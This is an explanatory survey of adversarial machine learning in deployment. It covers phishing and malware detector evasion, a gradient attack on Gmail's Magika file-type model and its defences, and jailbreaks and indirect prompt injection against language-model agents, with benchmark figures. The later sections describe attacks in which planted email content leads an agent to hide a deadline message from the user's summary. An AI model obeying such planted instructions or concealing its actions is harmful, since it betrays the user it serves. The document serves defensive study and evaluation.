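The formula also includes only the company's own losses. Suppose an ordinary error costs a payments company $10, and a successful attack costs the company $10 and a customer $990. For the company r is 1, so if p is 1% and A is 95%, it should accept an accuracy loss of no more than 0.95 points. If it includes the customer's loss, r is 100 and the limit is 47.7 points. A robust model that is 5 points less accurate would therefore increase the company's losses but reduce the combined losses of the company and its customers. Legal liability can narrow this difference by making the company pay for more of the harm.

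Counting harm to other people doesn't always favour the robust model, because ordinary errors can hurt them too. If ordinary errors in the example also cost customers $990, r is 1 again when everyone's losses are counted together. A hospital that gave up 5 points of accuracy to resist a rare fraud would expose patients to many more wrong diagnoses. The case for robustness to protect other people is strongest where an attack hurts them much more than an ordinary error does, as when a thief empties a customer's account but a false alarm only delays a payment.

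### Which attacks call for a robust model

To judge where robustness is worth its cost, Raff and colleagues sort attacks by what the attacker does and knows. Besides evasion and poisoning, they consider inversion, in which an attacker uses a model's answers to copy the model or recover private training data. A grey-box attacker knows some but not all details of the model.

| Attack | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
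|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Unrealistic | Unrealistic | Impractical |
| Inversion and model theft | Solvable | Solvable | Impractical |
| Evasion | Realistic | Realistic | Impractical |

"Unrealistic" attacks are unlikely unless the company is negligent, and "impractical" ones require so much information that few attackers would bother. "Solvable" attacks could happen, but companies have good defences other than a robust model. Only "realistic" attacks make a robust model important. Raff and colleagues judged these ratings for an average company, and warn that a particular company may face different risks.

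Some researchers rate all white-box attacks as impractical because an attacker who can see a model's internals usually has an easier option. A malware author, for example, can buy a standard "packing" tool, which disguises a program's contents, instead of computing a perturbation.

For poisoning, they recommend that companies cryptographically sign each training example and its label. If someone later changes either, the signature no longer matches, and the company can restore an earlier copy of the data. This doesn't stop an attacker who supplies bad data before the company signs it. For inversion, they recommend differential privacy, which adds calibrated randomness so that a model's answers reveal little about any one person in the training data.

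The remaining attack is evasion, which requires the attacker only to submit inputs and see the results. Raff and colleagues cite an experiment in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for those with full knowledge. The lower rate helps a spam filter's operator only a little, because a spammer who succeeds once can send the same message again. Even by this table, then, much of the security argument for robustness holds, because that argument was always mainly about evasion.

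The white-box column also understates the risk for companies that give customers a copy of the model. Raff and colleagues describe an antivirus product from Cylance that ran on users' computers. Anyone who examined the product could extract its list of trusted software, and malware containing text from that list then passed as harmless. They conclude that a robust model was one of the few workable remedies.

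### Defences outside the model

Raff and colleagues suggest several ways to make evasion attacks harder without making the model itself more robust. Developers can restrict who uses the model, for example by requiring a credit card or a physical security key. They can also retrain it regularly, so that an attack that took months to develop may stop working soon after it is ready.

Query limits work well with regular retraining. The quickest of Lowd and Meek's typical attacks on a spam filter took about 9,000 test messages. If each account can send 100 messages a day, an attacker with one account needs 90 days, and a company that retrains quarterly will have a new filter by then. But an attacker with 90 accounts can finish in a day, so the limit protects the filter only if new accounts are hard to get.

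Authentication can also make a model's mistakes matter less. Raff and colleagues describe a Chinese government tax system that used face recognition to approve invoices. Criminals used stolen photographs and deepfake videos to impersonate other people and obtained $77 million. A model trained to resist small perturbations might not have helped, because the faces matched those of the people being impersonated. Raff and colleagues would have required people to register in person and receive a cryptographic key, so that nobody could get an invoice approved with a matching face alone.

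Human review works best against attacks that people can see. Researchers have designed a printed pattern that defeats face recognition when worn on a hat, but a guard monitoring the camera would notice it and might watch the wearer more closely. Reviewing everything would remove much of the reason for having a model, so a company might have people review only the largest payments or the model's least certain answers.

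Raff and colleagues also recommend that every company carefully check a random sample of its model's decisions. The company can then estimate p instead of guessing it. If reviewers examine 3,000 random decisions and find no attacks, the company can be about 95% confident that p is below 0.1%, provided that the reviewers would recognise an attack. The company has to keep checking because the estimate only covers past decisions.

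These measures can greatly reduce the value of a robust model. Suppose attackers send 1% of inputs and r is 10, so the company could accept an accuracy loss of up to 8.7 points. If other defences stop 90% of the attacks before they reach the model, the limit falls to about 0.9 points. A robust model that loses 3 points of accuracy was worth using before the company added those defences but isn't afterwards.

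Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the other defences can inconvenience users and create work for staff, but the break-even formula leaves out these costs. If a login check drives away one honest customer in 50, and losing a customer costs as much as an ordinary error, the check is as expensive as a 2-point loss of accuracy. A fair comparison would measure the costs of the robust model and the other defences in the same way, and for some companies the robust model would be cheaper.

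### Where Raff and colleagues recommend robust models

Despite their title, Raff and colleagues recommend robust models for several kinds of organisation. Governments face hostile states that have the resources to try many methods at once, and banks face constant attacks because success pays so well. Companies that supply models for other companies' software should also consider robustness, because an attack on one supplier can affect all of its customers. A robust model is also a useful second line of defence after a data breach, which may give attackers the information they need for a white-box attack.

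*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) studies how extra computing at the time of use can make models more robust. It similarly recommends adversarial training mainly for security applications, because the training can harm performance on other data.

Even these organisations don't need to make every model robust. Raff and colleagues advise them to list their models, work out how someone might attack each one, and concentrate on those at highest risk. They also say that developers can get more protection for less money by using what they know about the problem. For malware, they cite *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* by Fleshman and colleagues, which trains a detector so that no feature of a file can lower the file's maliciousness score. An attacker then gains nothing by padding malware with text from trusted programs. The detector can't use signs that a file is harmless, which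 may make it less accurate, but its developer doesn't have to generate adversarial examples to train it.

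## What attackers do to deployed classifiers

Raff and colleagues advise most companies to secure the rest of a system before its model, partly because they found limited evidence of real attacks on models. How much evidence there is depends heavily on what counts as an attack. Criminals shape web pages, files and messages to get past classifiers, and these inputs are adversarial examples under the broad definition. But few if any criminals are known to have computed a perturbation from a model's gradients, as researchers usually do.

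### The search for attackers who compute gradients

At a seminar on machine learning security in July 2022, people from industry repeatedly told academic researchers that "real attackers guess". Some of those present then looked for evidence. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database and found no incident that stemmed from an adversarial example or involved gradients. They must have meant "adversarial example" in the narrow sense, because the database includes Tay, the chatbot that users tricked into agreeing with hateful statements.

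Apruzzese and colleagues also obtained data from a cybersecurity company's phishing detector, which uses deep learning to spot websites that imitate a trusted brand to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 pages, so experts had to sort them by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the detector's training data. Apruzzese and colleagues looked more closely at a small subset of the rest, and they have published screenshots of 100 evasive pages. The phishers had used tricks known for decades. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2025) mentions two of them, restyling the company's name and stretching its logo.

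Apruzzese and colleagues attribute most of the detector's failures to "natural" changes that its developers could not have predicted. Some of the 9,000 pages may therefore have caused the detector to fail by accident, and those pages would not be adversarial examples even in the broad sense.

The study was also unlikely to find the best attacks. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes how one commercial detector of this kind sorts pages. It scores how closely each page resembles the websites of known brands. If the page isn't a brand's own site, a high score marks it as phishing, a medium score sends it to a person for review, and a low score lets it through. A phisher who could compute gradients would try to push the score as low as possible, as Biggio and colleagues' simulated attacker did with malware. The detector would then let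 the page through without sending it to the experts' queue.

The 100 published pages are also a small sample. Even if they had been chosen at random and experts could always recognise a computed perturbation, finding none would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3% of the 9,000 pages, or about 270, contained one.

### Pages that fool people as well

A phishing page that gets past a detector still has to deceive a person. Draganovic and colleagues obtained hundreds of real phishing pages from late 2022 that a company's detector had failed to block. Most were so badly made that people would probably have noticed something wrong. The researchers chose 18 pages of varying quality and showed 126 volunteers screenshots of these and two genuine pages. They said the survey was about website content and didn't mention phishing. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed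 that each screenshot showed a page of a popular brand.

The phishing pages averaged about 4 overall, and the first five, mostly the hardest to spot, averaged about 4.5. People who knew a brand were slightly easier to deceive than people who didn't. Similarly, *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) found that people who said they visited a brand's website more often were worse at detecting phishing, probably because they were overconfident.

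These ratings overstate the danger of a typical evasive page, because the researchers deliberately included convincing ones. Someone who agrees that a screenshot shows a popular brand also won't necessarily type in a password. Even so, the results show why a phisher rarely needs an invisible perturbation. One of the first five pages was a copy of Facebook's login page without its footer, and another had a footer in the wrong style. A detector that compares images might react to such differences, but a person who isn't looking for them will usually miss them.

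### Altered logos

Ji and colleagues studied phishing on a much larger scale, using detectors from research papers rather than commercial ones. They collected 451,514 real phishing pages that appeared between July 2021 and July 2023. One of the detectors, Phishpedia, finds the logo on a page, compares it with a list of known logos, and checks whether the web address belongs to the brand. It caught 74.5% of the pages that imitated brands on its list. Adding about 100 newer logos to the roughly 3,000 already there raised this to 88.0%, so many of its failures had a simple fix that did not involve adversarial training.

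The researchers then examined by hand 6,000 pages that detectors had missed, 1,000 for each of six detectors. They could see what had changed in 73.6% of the pages that Phishpedia missed. The logo was out of date in 19.4%, had a different background in 15.7% and was missing in 8.8%. They describe these changes as evasion strategies, but the pages alone don't show what the phishers intended. Someone who copies an old version of a login page will also copy the old logo, even without knowing that a detector exists.

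In the other 26.4%, the logo looked much like the real one. Ji and colleagues analyzed 206 of these pages and found that 190 had similarity scores between 0.6 and the detector's threshold of 0.83. They suggest that attackers may be designing logos to stay under such thresholds. This is possible, but any page the detector misses because of its logo score must fall below the threshold, and a convincing copy will naturally fall only a little below it. Phishers also had little reason to tune their pages against a research detector that might not be protecting any of their victims.

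To compare kinds of change directly, the researchers altered the logos on the genuine pages of 110 brands and paired the pages with lookalike web addresses. The table shows the share of pages that each of two detectors recognised as phishing. PhishIntention does worse partly because it also requires signs that a page is asking for login details. The last row averages the results of five methods of computing a perturbation that people would find hard to see.

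| Change to the logo | Phishpedia | PhishIntention |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 23.9% |
| Removed | 11.4% | 0.8% |
| Colours changed | 17.9% | 12.3% |
| Blurred | 32.2% | 9.2% |
| Font changed | 34.7% | 13.2% |
| Rotated | 65.9% | 22.8% |
| Computed perturbation | 58.7% | 21.0% |

Removing a logo or changing its colours takes no knowledge of the detector, yet it did far more damage than the computed perturbations. The comparison somewhat understates what perturbations can do, because the researchers computed them against one model and then tried them on others. An attacker with the detector's own parameters could probably compute more effective ones. The researchers checked 500 of the altered images themselves but did not test whether other people would trust the pages. A page with no logo might get past the detector but fool fewer people.

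Someone who runs a detector like Phishpedia would therefore learn more from testing it on recoloured, blurred and missing logos than on small perturbations.

### Why simple methods are usually enough

Simple changes don't have to work often to be worthwhile to an attacker. *SpacePhish* (Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan, 2022) found that easy, realistic changes to phishing pages reduced detectors' performance by 3% to 10%, though some detectors withstood the most realistic attacks. If a detector normally catches 95% of a phisher's 1,000 pages, 50 get through. A simple change that lowers the detection rate to 90% would double that to 100, for almost no effort.

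Researchers usually measure the effort a black-box attack takes by the number of queries, or test inputs, it needs. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that this leaves out the attacker's time. They studied a 2021 competition in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. A criminal who wants to start stealing passwords today might well prefer the third-place team's approach. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing rather than on adversarial machine learning.

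Research papers rarely consider such costs. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in money, and none accounted for human effort. One comment that Apruzzese and colleagues quote suggests that computing the perturbation is less expensive than building a tool that produces many different attacks without leaving an obvious signature that defenders could block.

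Attackers also have to beat whole systems. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam filter, which has four layers that mix machine learning with other techniques. The early layers stop attacks that depend on volume, such as sending thousands of test messages. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few messages reach. The system doesn't respond immediately, so spammers may not know which layer caught them, or even that a model was involved. Lowd and Meek's attacker, who learned from a filter's answer to each test message, would struggle against such a system.

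Network intrusion detection systems watch the traffic on an organisation's network for signs of a break-in. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that gradient-based attacks on these systems are impractical, because outsiders can't see the model's gradients and the system isn't built to answer their queries.

Relationships between measurements also limit what an attacker can change. A detector might record that a connection sent 10 packets containing 5,000 bytes, an average of 500 bytes each. A perturbation that raised only the average to 550 would describe traffic that cannot exist. To produce that average, the attacker would have to send more data or fewer packets, which would also change the byte or packet count and might spoil the attack.

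*A No-Defense Defense* considers blind changes, which an attacker makes without knowing or querying the model, more practical. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion about practicality and criticises earlier reviews for ignoring that modern models change over time.

Both papers also cite work by Apruzzese and others to show that nobody has identified a real attacker who computes gradients, so neither provides an independent search. Their technical arguments are stronger evidence, but they apply mainly to attackers who are still outside the network and can't obtain a copy of the model.

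*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, by Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, compares the threat models of the six most studied kinds of attack with how organisations use AI. They point out that researchers often study a model by itself, although in practice it is part of a larger pipeline. A pipeline can protect a model by hiding it, but it can also depend on a model that nobody thought of as a target, as happened at Gmail.

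### The model that routes Gmail's attachments

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio et al., 2025) provides the strongest evidence that gradient attacks can threaten a deployed system. Gmail can't practically run its most advanced malware scanners on every attachment. It first looks for signs of known malware, then identifies the file's type and sends the file to a scanner that specialises in that type. A neural network called Magika helps identify the type.

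Magika identifies a file's type so that the file can be sent to the right scanner, which checks whether it is dangerous. If Magika mistakes a malicious PDF for another type of file, the PDF may go to a scanner that isn't designed to detect malicious PDFs. An attacker can then avoid the difficult task of fooling the PDF scanner. Magika's developers had warned that it wasn't designed to resist adversarial examples. Google used it because it was more accurate than older methods, and reported that it allowed specialised scanners to check 11% more files.

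Google had also published Magika. At the time of the study, the public version had the same parameters as the one in Gmail, so anybody could have carried out a white-box attack. Raff and colleagues' rating of white-box evasion as impractical therefore did not apply to Magika.

Nasr and colleagues used gradients to choose which bytes of a file to change, and changed only bytes that could be altered without breaking the file. Across seven common formats, changing 13 bytes made Magika misidentify the file in 90% of cases. With more changes, the attack always succeeded. Magika reads 1,536 bytes of each file, so 13 bytes is less than 1% of its input.

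The 90% is the rate of misidentification, not the share of malware that would have reached an inbox. The researchers report a single demonstration against the complete system. They took a malicious PDF that popular antivirus programs did not detect, altered it to get past Magika and Gmail's other file-type checks, and successfully emailed it to their own account. They also had to remove the file's extension, because Gmail appeared to send anything labelled as a PDF straight to the PDF scanner. Without the extension, the file might not open on some victims' computers, and some victims might not try to open it. The researchers, mostly from Google and Google DeepMind, had Gmail's permission.

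The demonstration still weakens the common explanation that criminals don't use gradients because something else is always easier. Hiding malware from a specialised scanner usually takes laborious work by an expert. The demonstration needed only modest changes to a published method for attacking language models, and it didn't have to fool the specialised scanner at all.

The researchers then tested two defences. Retraining Magika from a different random starting point and keeping the new parameters secret reduced the success rate of 10-byte changes from about 90% to 35%, but an attacker could recover most of that loss by training several substitute models and fooling them all at once. Adversarial training against 10-byte changes lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, which means 20,000 more mistakes per million files. Training against 15-byte changes lowered it below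 90%. In both cases, attacks that changed more bytes than the training limit succeeded almost every time.

One defence, which Google has deployed in Gmail, scrambles a file's bytes before the model reads them, using one round of a standard encryption method and a secret key. The model learns to recognise scrambled files, but an attacker without the key can't train a good substitute model. Even an attacker who trained 512 substitutes needed to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. The scrambling adds less than a millionth of a second per file.

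This defence depends on a small, replaceable secret of the kind Carlini and colleagues allow, and it would fail if the key leaked. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker could do better by testing files directly on the deployed model, and that the number of bytes changed is a poor measure of effort, since a motivated attacker can change more. The defence mainly removes the advantage that attackers gained when Google published the model. Removing it was sensible because it closed the easiest route without the loss of accuracy that adversarial training would have caused.

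### How prepared companies are

Google had specialists who could find and repair this weakness, but most organisations don't. *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (Anderson, 2021) contrasted more than 2,300 research papers from the previous six years with a survey in which almost 90% of companies and government bodies said they weren't equipped to protect their models. The paper added that many of those concerned about the problem didn't know where to begin.

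The figure of almost 90% probably comes from the 2020 survey that Chen and Liu cite, where it stands for 25 of 28 organisations. If so, the true share could plausibly have been anywhere from about 73% to 96%, even if the 28 had been a random sample. The survey also predates the spread of chatbots, which has probably made more companies aware of attacks on AI.

A later survey of practitioners, which Kathrin Grosse presented at the 2022 seminar, suggests that some companies are unconcerned as well as unprepared. When asked whether they secured their machine-learning systems, practitioners replied, "Why do so?" Apruzzese and colleagues consider this reasonable, since the attacks that companies see use simple methods and give them little reason to prioritise complicated defences. But if a company has never looked for attacks on its models, having seen none is weak evidence that none occurred.

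### Why missing reports prove little

A successful evasion attack usually leaves no trace that would prompt an investigation. When malware gets past a filter, the victim may notice the damage weeks later. Investigators will want to know what the malware did and how to remove it, but they may never ask why the filter missed it. If they do ask, they may be unable to tell whether the attacker computed the change that fooled the filter or found it by luck. Apruzzese and colleagues call this a "probatio diabolica", a legal term for a proof that is almost impossible to provide. They concede that real attackers may compute gradients without anyone being able to prove it, and they want researchers to develop forensic methods for recognising adversarial examples.

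According to Miao et al. (2023), Google's phishing detector was producing more than 3.5 million warnings a week in July 2022. No team of experts could inspect by hand all the pages it flagged, let alone all those it passed as harmless.

Companies that discover an attack have reasons to keep quiet. An announcement could alarm customers, invite lawsuits and show other criminals what works. An attack that a bank quietly fixes would therefore never reach the AI Incident Database. *Position* (2024), which proposes a standard way to describe AI security incidents, tries to establish what organisations could realistically share. It also reports recent evidence of attacks on real systems, including bypassed malware detectors. But a report of a bypassed detector doesn't show that a criminal was responsible or that anyone used gradients.

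None of this is evidence that secret gradient attacks are common. Security companies examine a great deal of malware and phishing, and they would probably have found some of these attacks if they were widespread. As recently as 2025, Nasr and colleagues, several of whom work at a company that attackers constantly target, wrote that there were very few cases of criminals using gradients to harm a real system. The available reports are good evidence that such attacks are uncommon, but weaker evidence that they never happen.

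Past attacks are weaker evidence about the future, because attackers choose methods by cost, and the cost of a successful attack changes as defences improve. If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, each success costs c/p on average. Suppose changing a logo's colours costs a phisher $10 per page and works 20% of the time, while a computed perturbation costs $180 and works 90% of the time. A success costs $50 with the simple method and $200 with the perturbation, so the phisher changes the colours. If the company improves its detector so that recoloured logos work only 4% of the time, the simple method costs $250 per success, and the perturbation becomes the better choice.

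The company should still fix the simple weakness, since doing so raises the phisher's cost per success from $50 to $200. But it can't assume that attacks after the fix will resemble the ones it saw before. Phishers would also switch methods while the simple one still worked if someone sold a tool that cut the cost of a perturbation from $180 to $30, because each success would then cost them about $33 instead of $50.

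## How language models and agents change the case

An attacker fools a phishing detector by making it put a malicious page in the wrong category. A language model writes a reply to whatever it reads instead of choosing from a fixed list of categories. Developers increasingly connect language models to tools that can send emails, edit code or make purchases. A model with such tools is called an agent.

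Most of the research concerns jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get past the model's refusals, and indirect prompt injections, in which someone else attacks the user by planting instructions in an email, a web page or a file.

### Attackers who may write anything

Tests on image classifiers need a limit on the attacker because the right answer depends on the input. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, point out that replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog is not an interesting attack, since the model should then answer "dog". Researchers capped the size of the perturbation so that the image still showed a cat. Jailbreak tests don't need a cap, because a model that should never explain how to build a bomb fails if it does so in response to any prompt. Researchers therefore almost always let the attacker write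 anything.

This removes the objection that attackers don't need their changes to be imperceptible. Gilmer and colleagues' scheme would put a jailbreaker in the same category as a thief who can hold anything up to a stolen phone, because no one else is looking. An attacker who plants instructions has a little less freedom and may want to hide them, but mainly from a user who reads the agent's final answer and not every page it visited. The finding that real attackers rarely compute gradients also matters less here, because the best known attacks on language models are written by hand. The people who got a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot to do things it wasn't meant to do used much the same method as experts do.

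But the cap also made results comparable. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, write the quantity that a robustness test tries to measure as

max d(f(x), f(x′)) over all x′ in C(x),

where f is the model, x the original input, C(x) the set of inputs the attacker may use instead, and d the distance between two outputs. For an image classifier, C(x) might be every image within 8/255 of x, and d is 1 if the label changes and 0 if it doesn't. For a language model, C(x) has no boundary and nobody has a good formula for d. Two replies can share nearly all their words and differ in the one detail that makes a recipe dangerous. The output f(x) is also a probability distribution over possible replies, so the same prompt may get a refusal nine times and an answer the tenth.

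### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

Rando's collaborators include Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, who broke or tested many of the earlier defences for image classifiers. The group argues that researchers never solved even the problem of small perturbations and have now moved on to problems that are harder in three ways.

The first difficulty is defining a successful attack. "Harmful" has no formal definition, and people without expertise struggle to tell whether a set of bomb instructions would work. A user can also ask a model to repeat harmful text that the user supplied, which produces harmful output but teaches the user nothing. Rando and colleagues regard this as a trivial attack that exposes no new weakness. Microsoft might disagree, since this is part of what went wrong with its chatbot Tay. Whether such an attack counts as a success therefore depends on what the deployer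 wants to prevent.

The attacker's powers are also hard to bound. If a developer publishes a model's parameters, an attacker can retrain it. Testing an image classifier against retraining would be pointless, because anyone who can retrain it can make it inaccurate. But retraining a language model is useful to someone who wants forbidden information from it, even if the model becomes worse at everything else.

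The problem is harder to solve for language models because text is discrete. An attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount, as they can a pixel, so gradients are a poor guide to which change will help. Automated attacks found worse inputs than people could for image models, but people still outperform them on language models. The weakness of automated attacks undermines adversarial training, which depends on finding something close to the worst input at every step. Developers mostly train on attacks they already know about, and a new one may not resemble them. Certifying a model also requires specifying the set of attacks it should withstand, which nobody has managed to do for language models.

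Finally, researchers usually use another language model, known as a judge, to decide whether each attack worked. Judges often count any reply that isn't a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if the reply is harmless. An attacker may also be able to fool the judge. And a defence that filters outputs with a model similar to the judge can score almost perfectly without being much use.

Even a fairly good judge can make a defence look much less effective than it is. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 attacks succeed, and that the judge correctly flags 90% of the successes but also wrongly flags 3% of the failures. It will flag about 47 attacks in total. If a new defence cuts the true number of successes by three-quarters, from 20 to 5, the number flagged will fall by little more than a quarter, to about 34.

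Rando and colleagues acknowledge that prompt injection is easier to judge than jailbreaking, because a program can check whether an agent sent an email it shouldn't have. But it is difficult to build a realistic setting with an inbox, files and working tools. Developers also update their closed models without notice, so a researcher who repeats a test may be testing a different system.

Some of the counterarguments that Rando and colleagues discuss are good. The work may be harder only because researchers have finally taken on the real problem rather than inventing toy problems for language models. Preventing certain outputs may also be easier than labeling every possible picture correctly, although a user can sometimes get forbidden information by asking for it in innocent-looking parts. Newer models seem harder to attack, but Rando and colleagues reply that this is progress against average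 attacks and that the worst case has barely improved.

### The case for simpler problems

Schwinn and colleagues independently reached a similar diagnosis and focus on the remedy. They want researchers to separate what a model should refuse from whether an attacker can overcome its refusals. Most tests combine the two. Some benchmarks, for example, count reproducing copyrighted text as a security failure. But some developers never trained their models to avoid this, so those models may do it without any attack. Their low scores then reflect a design choice rather than a lack of robustness.

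One proposal is to test a single, narrow behaviour, such as whether a model will use slurs when told to. A program can detect a slur far more reliably than a judge can assess harm, and people from different backgrounds are less likely to disagree about the result. Schwinn and colleagues also suggest training a model to withhold a key unless it receives a particular hidden input. Researchers would then know that a successful attack exists, so if they failed to find one, they could attribute the failure to their attack method.

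An attack with no size limit should always succeed against an image classifier, and checking this exposed faulty tests. The check doesn't work for language models, because attackers already have no size limit and still often fail. A low success rate may mean that the model is robust or that the attack is weak, and the usual checks don't show which. The hidden key would replace the image classifier check.

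They would also prefer academics to study open models that don't change, using shared code and public leaderboards, rather than compete to break the latest commercial product. They expect few outsiders to recheck published defences the way researchers did for image classifiers, because the work now costs too much.

This programme could repeat the history of small perturbations, which were also a simple, measurable problem. Researchers spent years improving a score that was a poor measure of security. Schwinn and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They note that people have found simple rewordings that automated attacks had missed and that defeat most leading models. Real products also surround the model with filters and monitoring, which a narrow test leaves out. Rando and colleagues sensibly suggest, much as Gilmer and colleagues did in 2018, that a paper should state whether it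 studies a real security problem or a simplified scientific one, and that reviewers should judge it accordingly. A company choosing a chatbot would learn little from a test with hidden keys, but it might later benefit from the better attacks that such tests help researchers develop.

Language models also give defenders an advantage, because a filter can read the model's reply and block it if it contains something dangerous, however strange the prompt was. An image classifier outputs only a label, which leaves a filter nothing to inspect. Schwinn and colleagues cite strong results from filters that check replies.

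### What persistence does to a refusal

Many safety benchmarks send a model one hostile prompt and record whether it refuses. In *Proprietary Problems*, a Cisco report, Conley and Chang (2026) compared single-prompt attacks with conversations in which the attacker could respond to a refusal and try again. They tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts and, across all 15 models combined, made 6,986 attacks within 1,456 conversations. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against six of the models.

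| Model | Single prompts | Attacks within conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally resistant to single-prompt attacks, but attacks within conversations succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.4. A buyer who looked only at single-prompt results would miss this difference, and would also reject Nova 2 Lite, which had the lowest attack success rate of all 15 models in conversations. Turning on Grok's reasoning, in which the model works through a problem before it answers, halved the attack success rate in conversations. A deployer might choose that setting for speed or price without realising that it affects security.

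The two columns don't isolate the effect of persistence, because the tests seem to have used different sets of attacks. That may be why all three of Amazon's Nova models did better in conversations, which is hard to explain if persistence only helps the attacker. Small differences between models are also unreliable. With about 466 attacks per model, the usual margin of error for Opus 4.5 is about 3 percentage points either way, but that treats every attack as independent, and there were nearly five per conversation. If the results of attacks in the same conversation had a correlation of 0.5, the margin would be about 5 points, and Conley and Chang's data would not be enough to distinguish most of the better models.

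The 7.89% rate is a share of attacks, but an attacker who needs only one success cares about the share of conversations with at least one. If each conversation contained 4.8 attacks, that share could be anywhere from about 8%, if the successes all fell in the same few conversations, to 38%, if no conversation had more than one.

These figures don't measure how often attackers succeed against products, because Cisco, which sells AI security services, chose its prompts partly for their past success and tested the models without the filters and instructions that a deployer would normally add. Chang told Help Net Security, in *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, that such guardrails reduce the risk but don't eliminate it. The pattern isn't limited to closed models, since an earlier Cisco study of eight models with published parameters found success rates two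 to ten times as high in conversations as with single prompts.

### Instructions from strangers

Someone who hires an assistant to sort the post expects the assistant to read a stranger's letter without obeying the instructions in it. This is difficult for language models because they receive both the user's request and the letter as text.

A public competition with $40,000 in prizes tested this weakness. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. Each of the 41 scenarios gave the agent an ordinary task and let the attacker write one part of what the agent read. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker uses a marketing email to try to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and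 leave it out of its summary.

In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. A program checked the action, and a language model usually judged the answer. Checking for a specific action, such as whether an email was marked as read, avoids much of the vagueness that Rando and colleagues complain about.

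The attackers succeeded 8,648 times, or in 3.2% of attempts. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more capable models were only slightly more robust, if at all. Even the 0.5% rate amounts to about 100 successful attacks, if each model received an equal share of the attempts. Some approaches worked across 21 of the scenarios and on models from several developers, so an attacker who finds one may be able to reuse it widely.

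Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. A real attacker would have to guess much of this. Participants did have that advantage, but the percentages average over novices, experts and failed first drafts, so a skilled attacker could succeed much more often than 3.2% of the time. Real attackers can also often practise by subscribing to the same agent as the victim and trying an attack there first, just as a spammer can test messages on a private account.

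These are still simulations. Dziemian and colleagues cite a series of demonstrations against products in use, several of them by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. These demonstrations show that the attacks work outside the laboratory, but not how often criminals use them. Better evidence may come from a newer contest, a three-week bounty for prompt injections against agents in the form that companies deploy, which the developer Reflection describes in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

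### Progress, and how to read it

Developers now publish prompt injection results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, reports that the model's largest gains in agent safety were in resisting prompt injection. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in any of 129 test scenarios where the model used a web browser.

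This result is impressive, but Anthropic was testing its own product. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of what attackers do, zero failures would only show with 95% confidence that fewer than about 2.3% of such scenarios are vulnerable. The Decoder also reports that OpenAI conceded in December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

OpenAI's figures suggest that an attack's success rate depends heavily on how it reaches the model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks typed directly into the chat, but on 3.77% of those hidden in content that an agent processed. A deployer who relies on a single figure for prompt injection could therefore misjudge the failure rate by a factor of about 75.

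The number of attempts matters just as much. The table lists several tests of Anthropic's models. The last column shows what the success rate would have been if every attempt had the same, independent chance of success.

| Model and test | One attempt | After several attempts | Expected if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
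| Opus 4.6, operating a screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | almost 100% |
| Opus 4.8, newer benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |
| Opus 5, newer benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the Opus 4.6 figures from VentureBeat, and the figures for the two later models from TechFeed, a Japanese technology site. The newer benchmark uses 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios.

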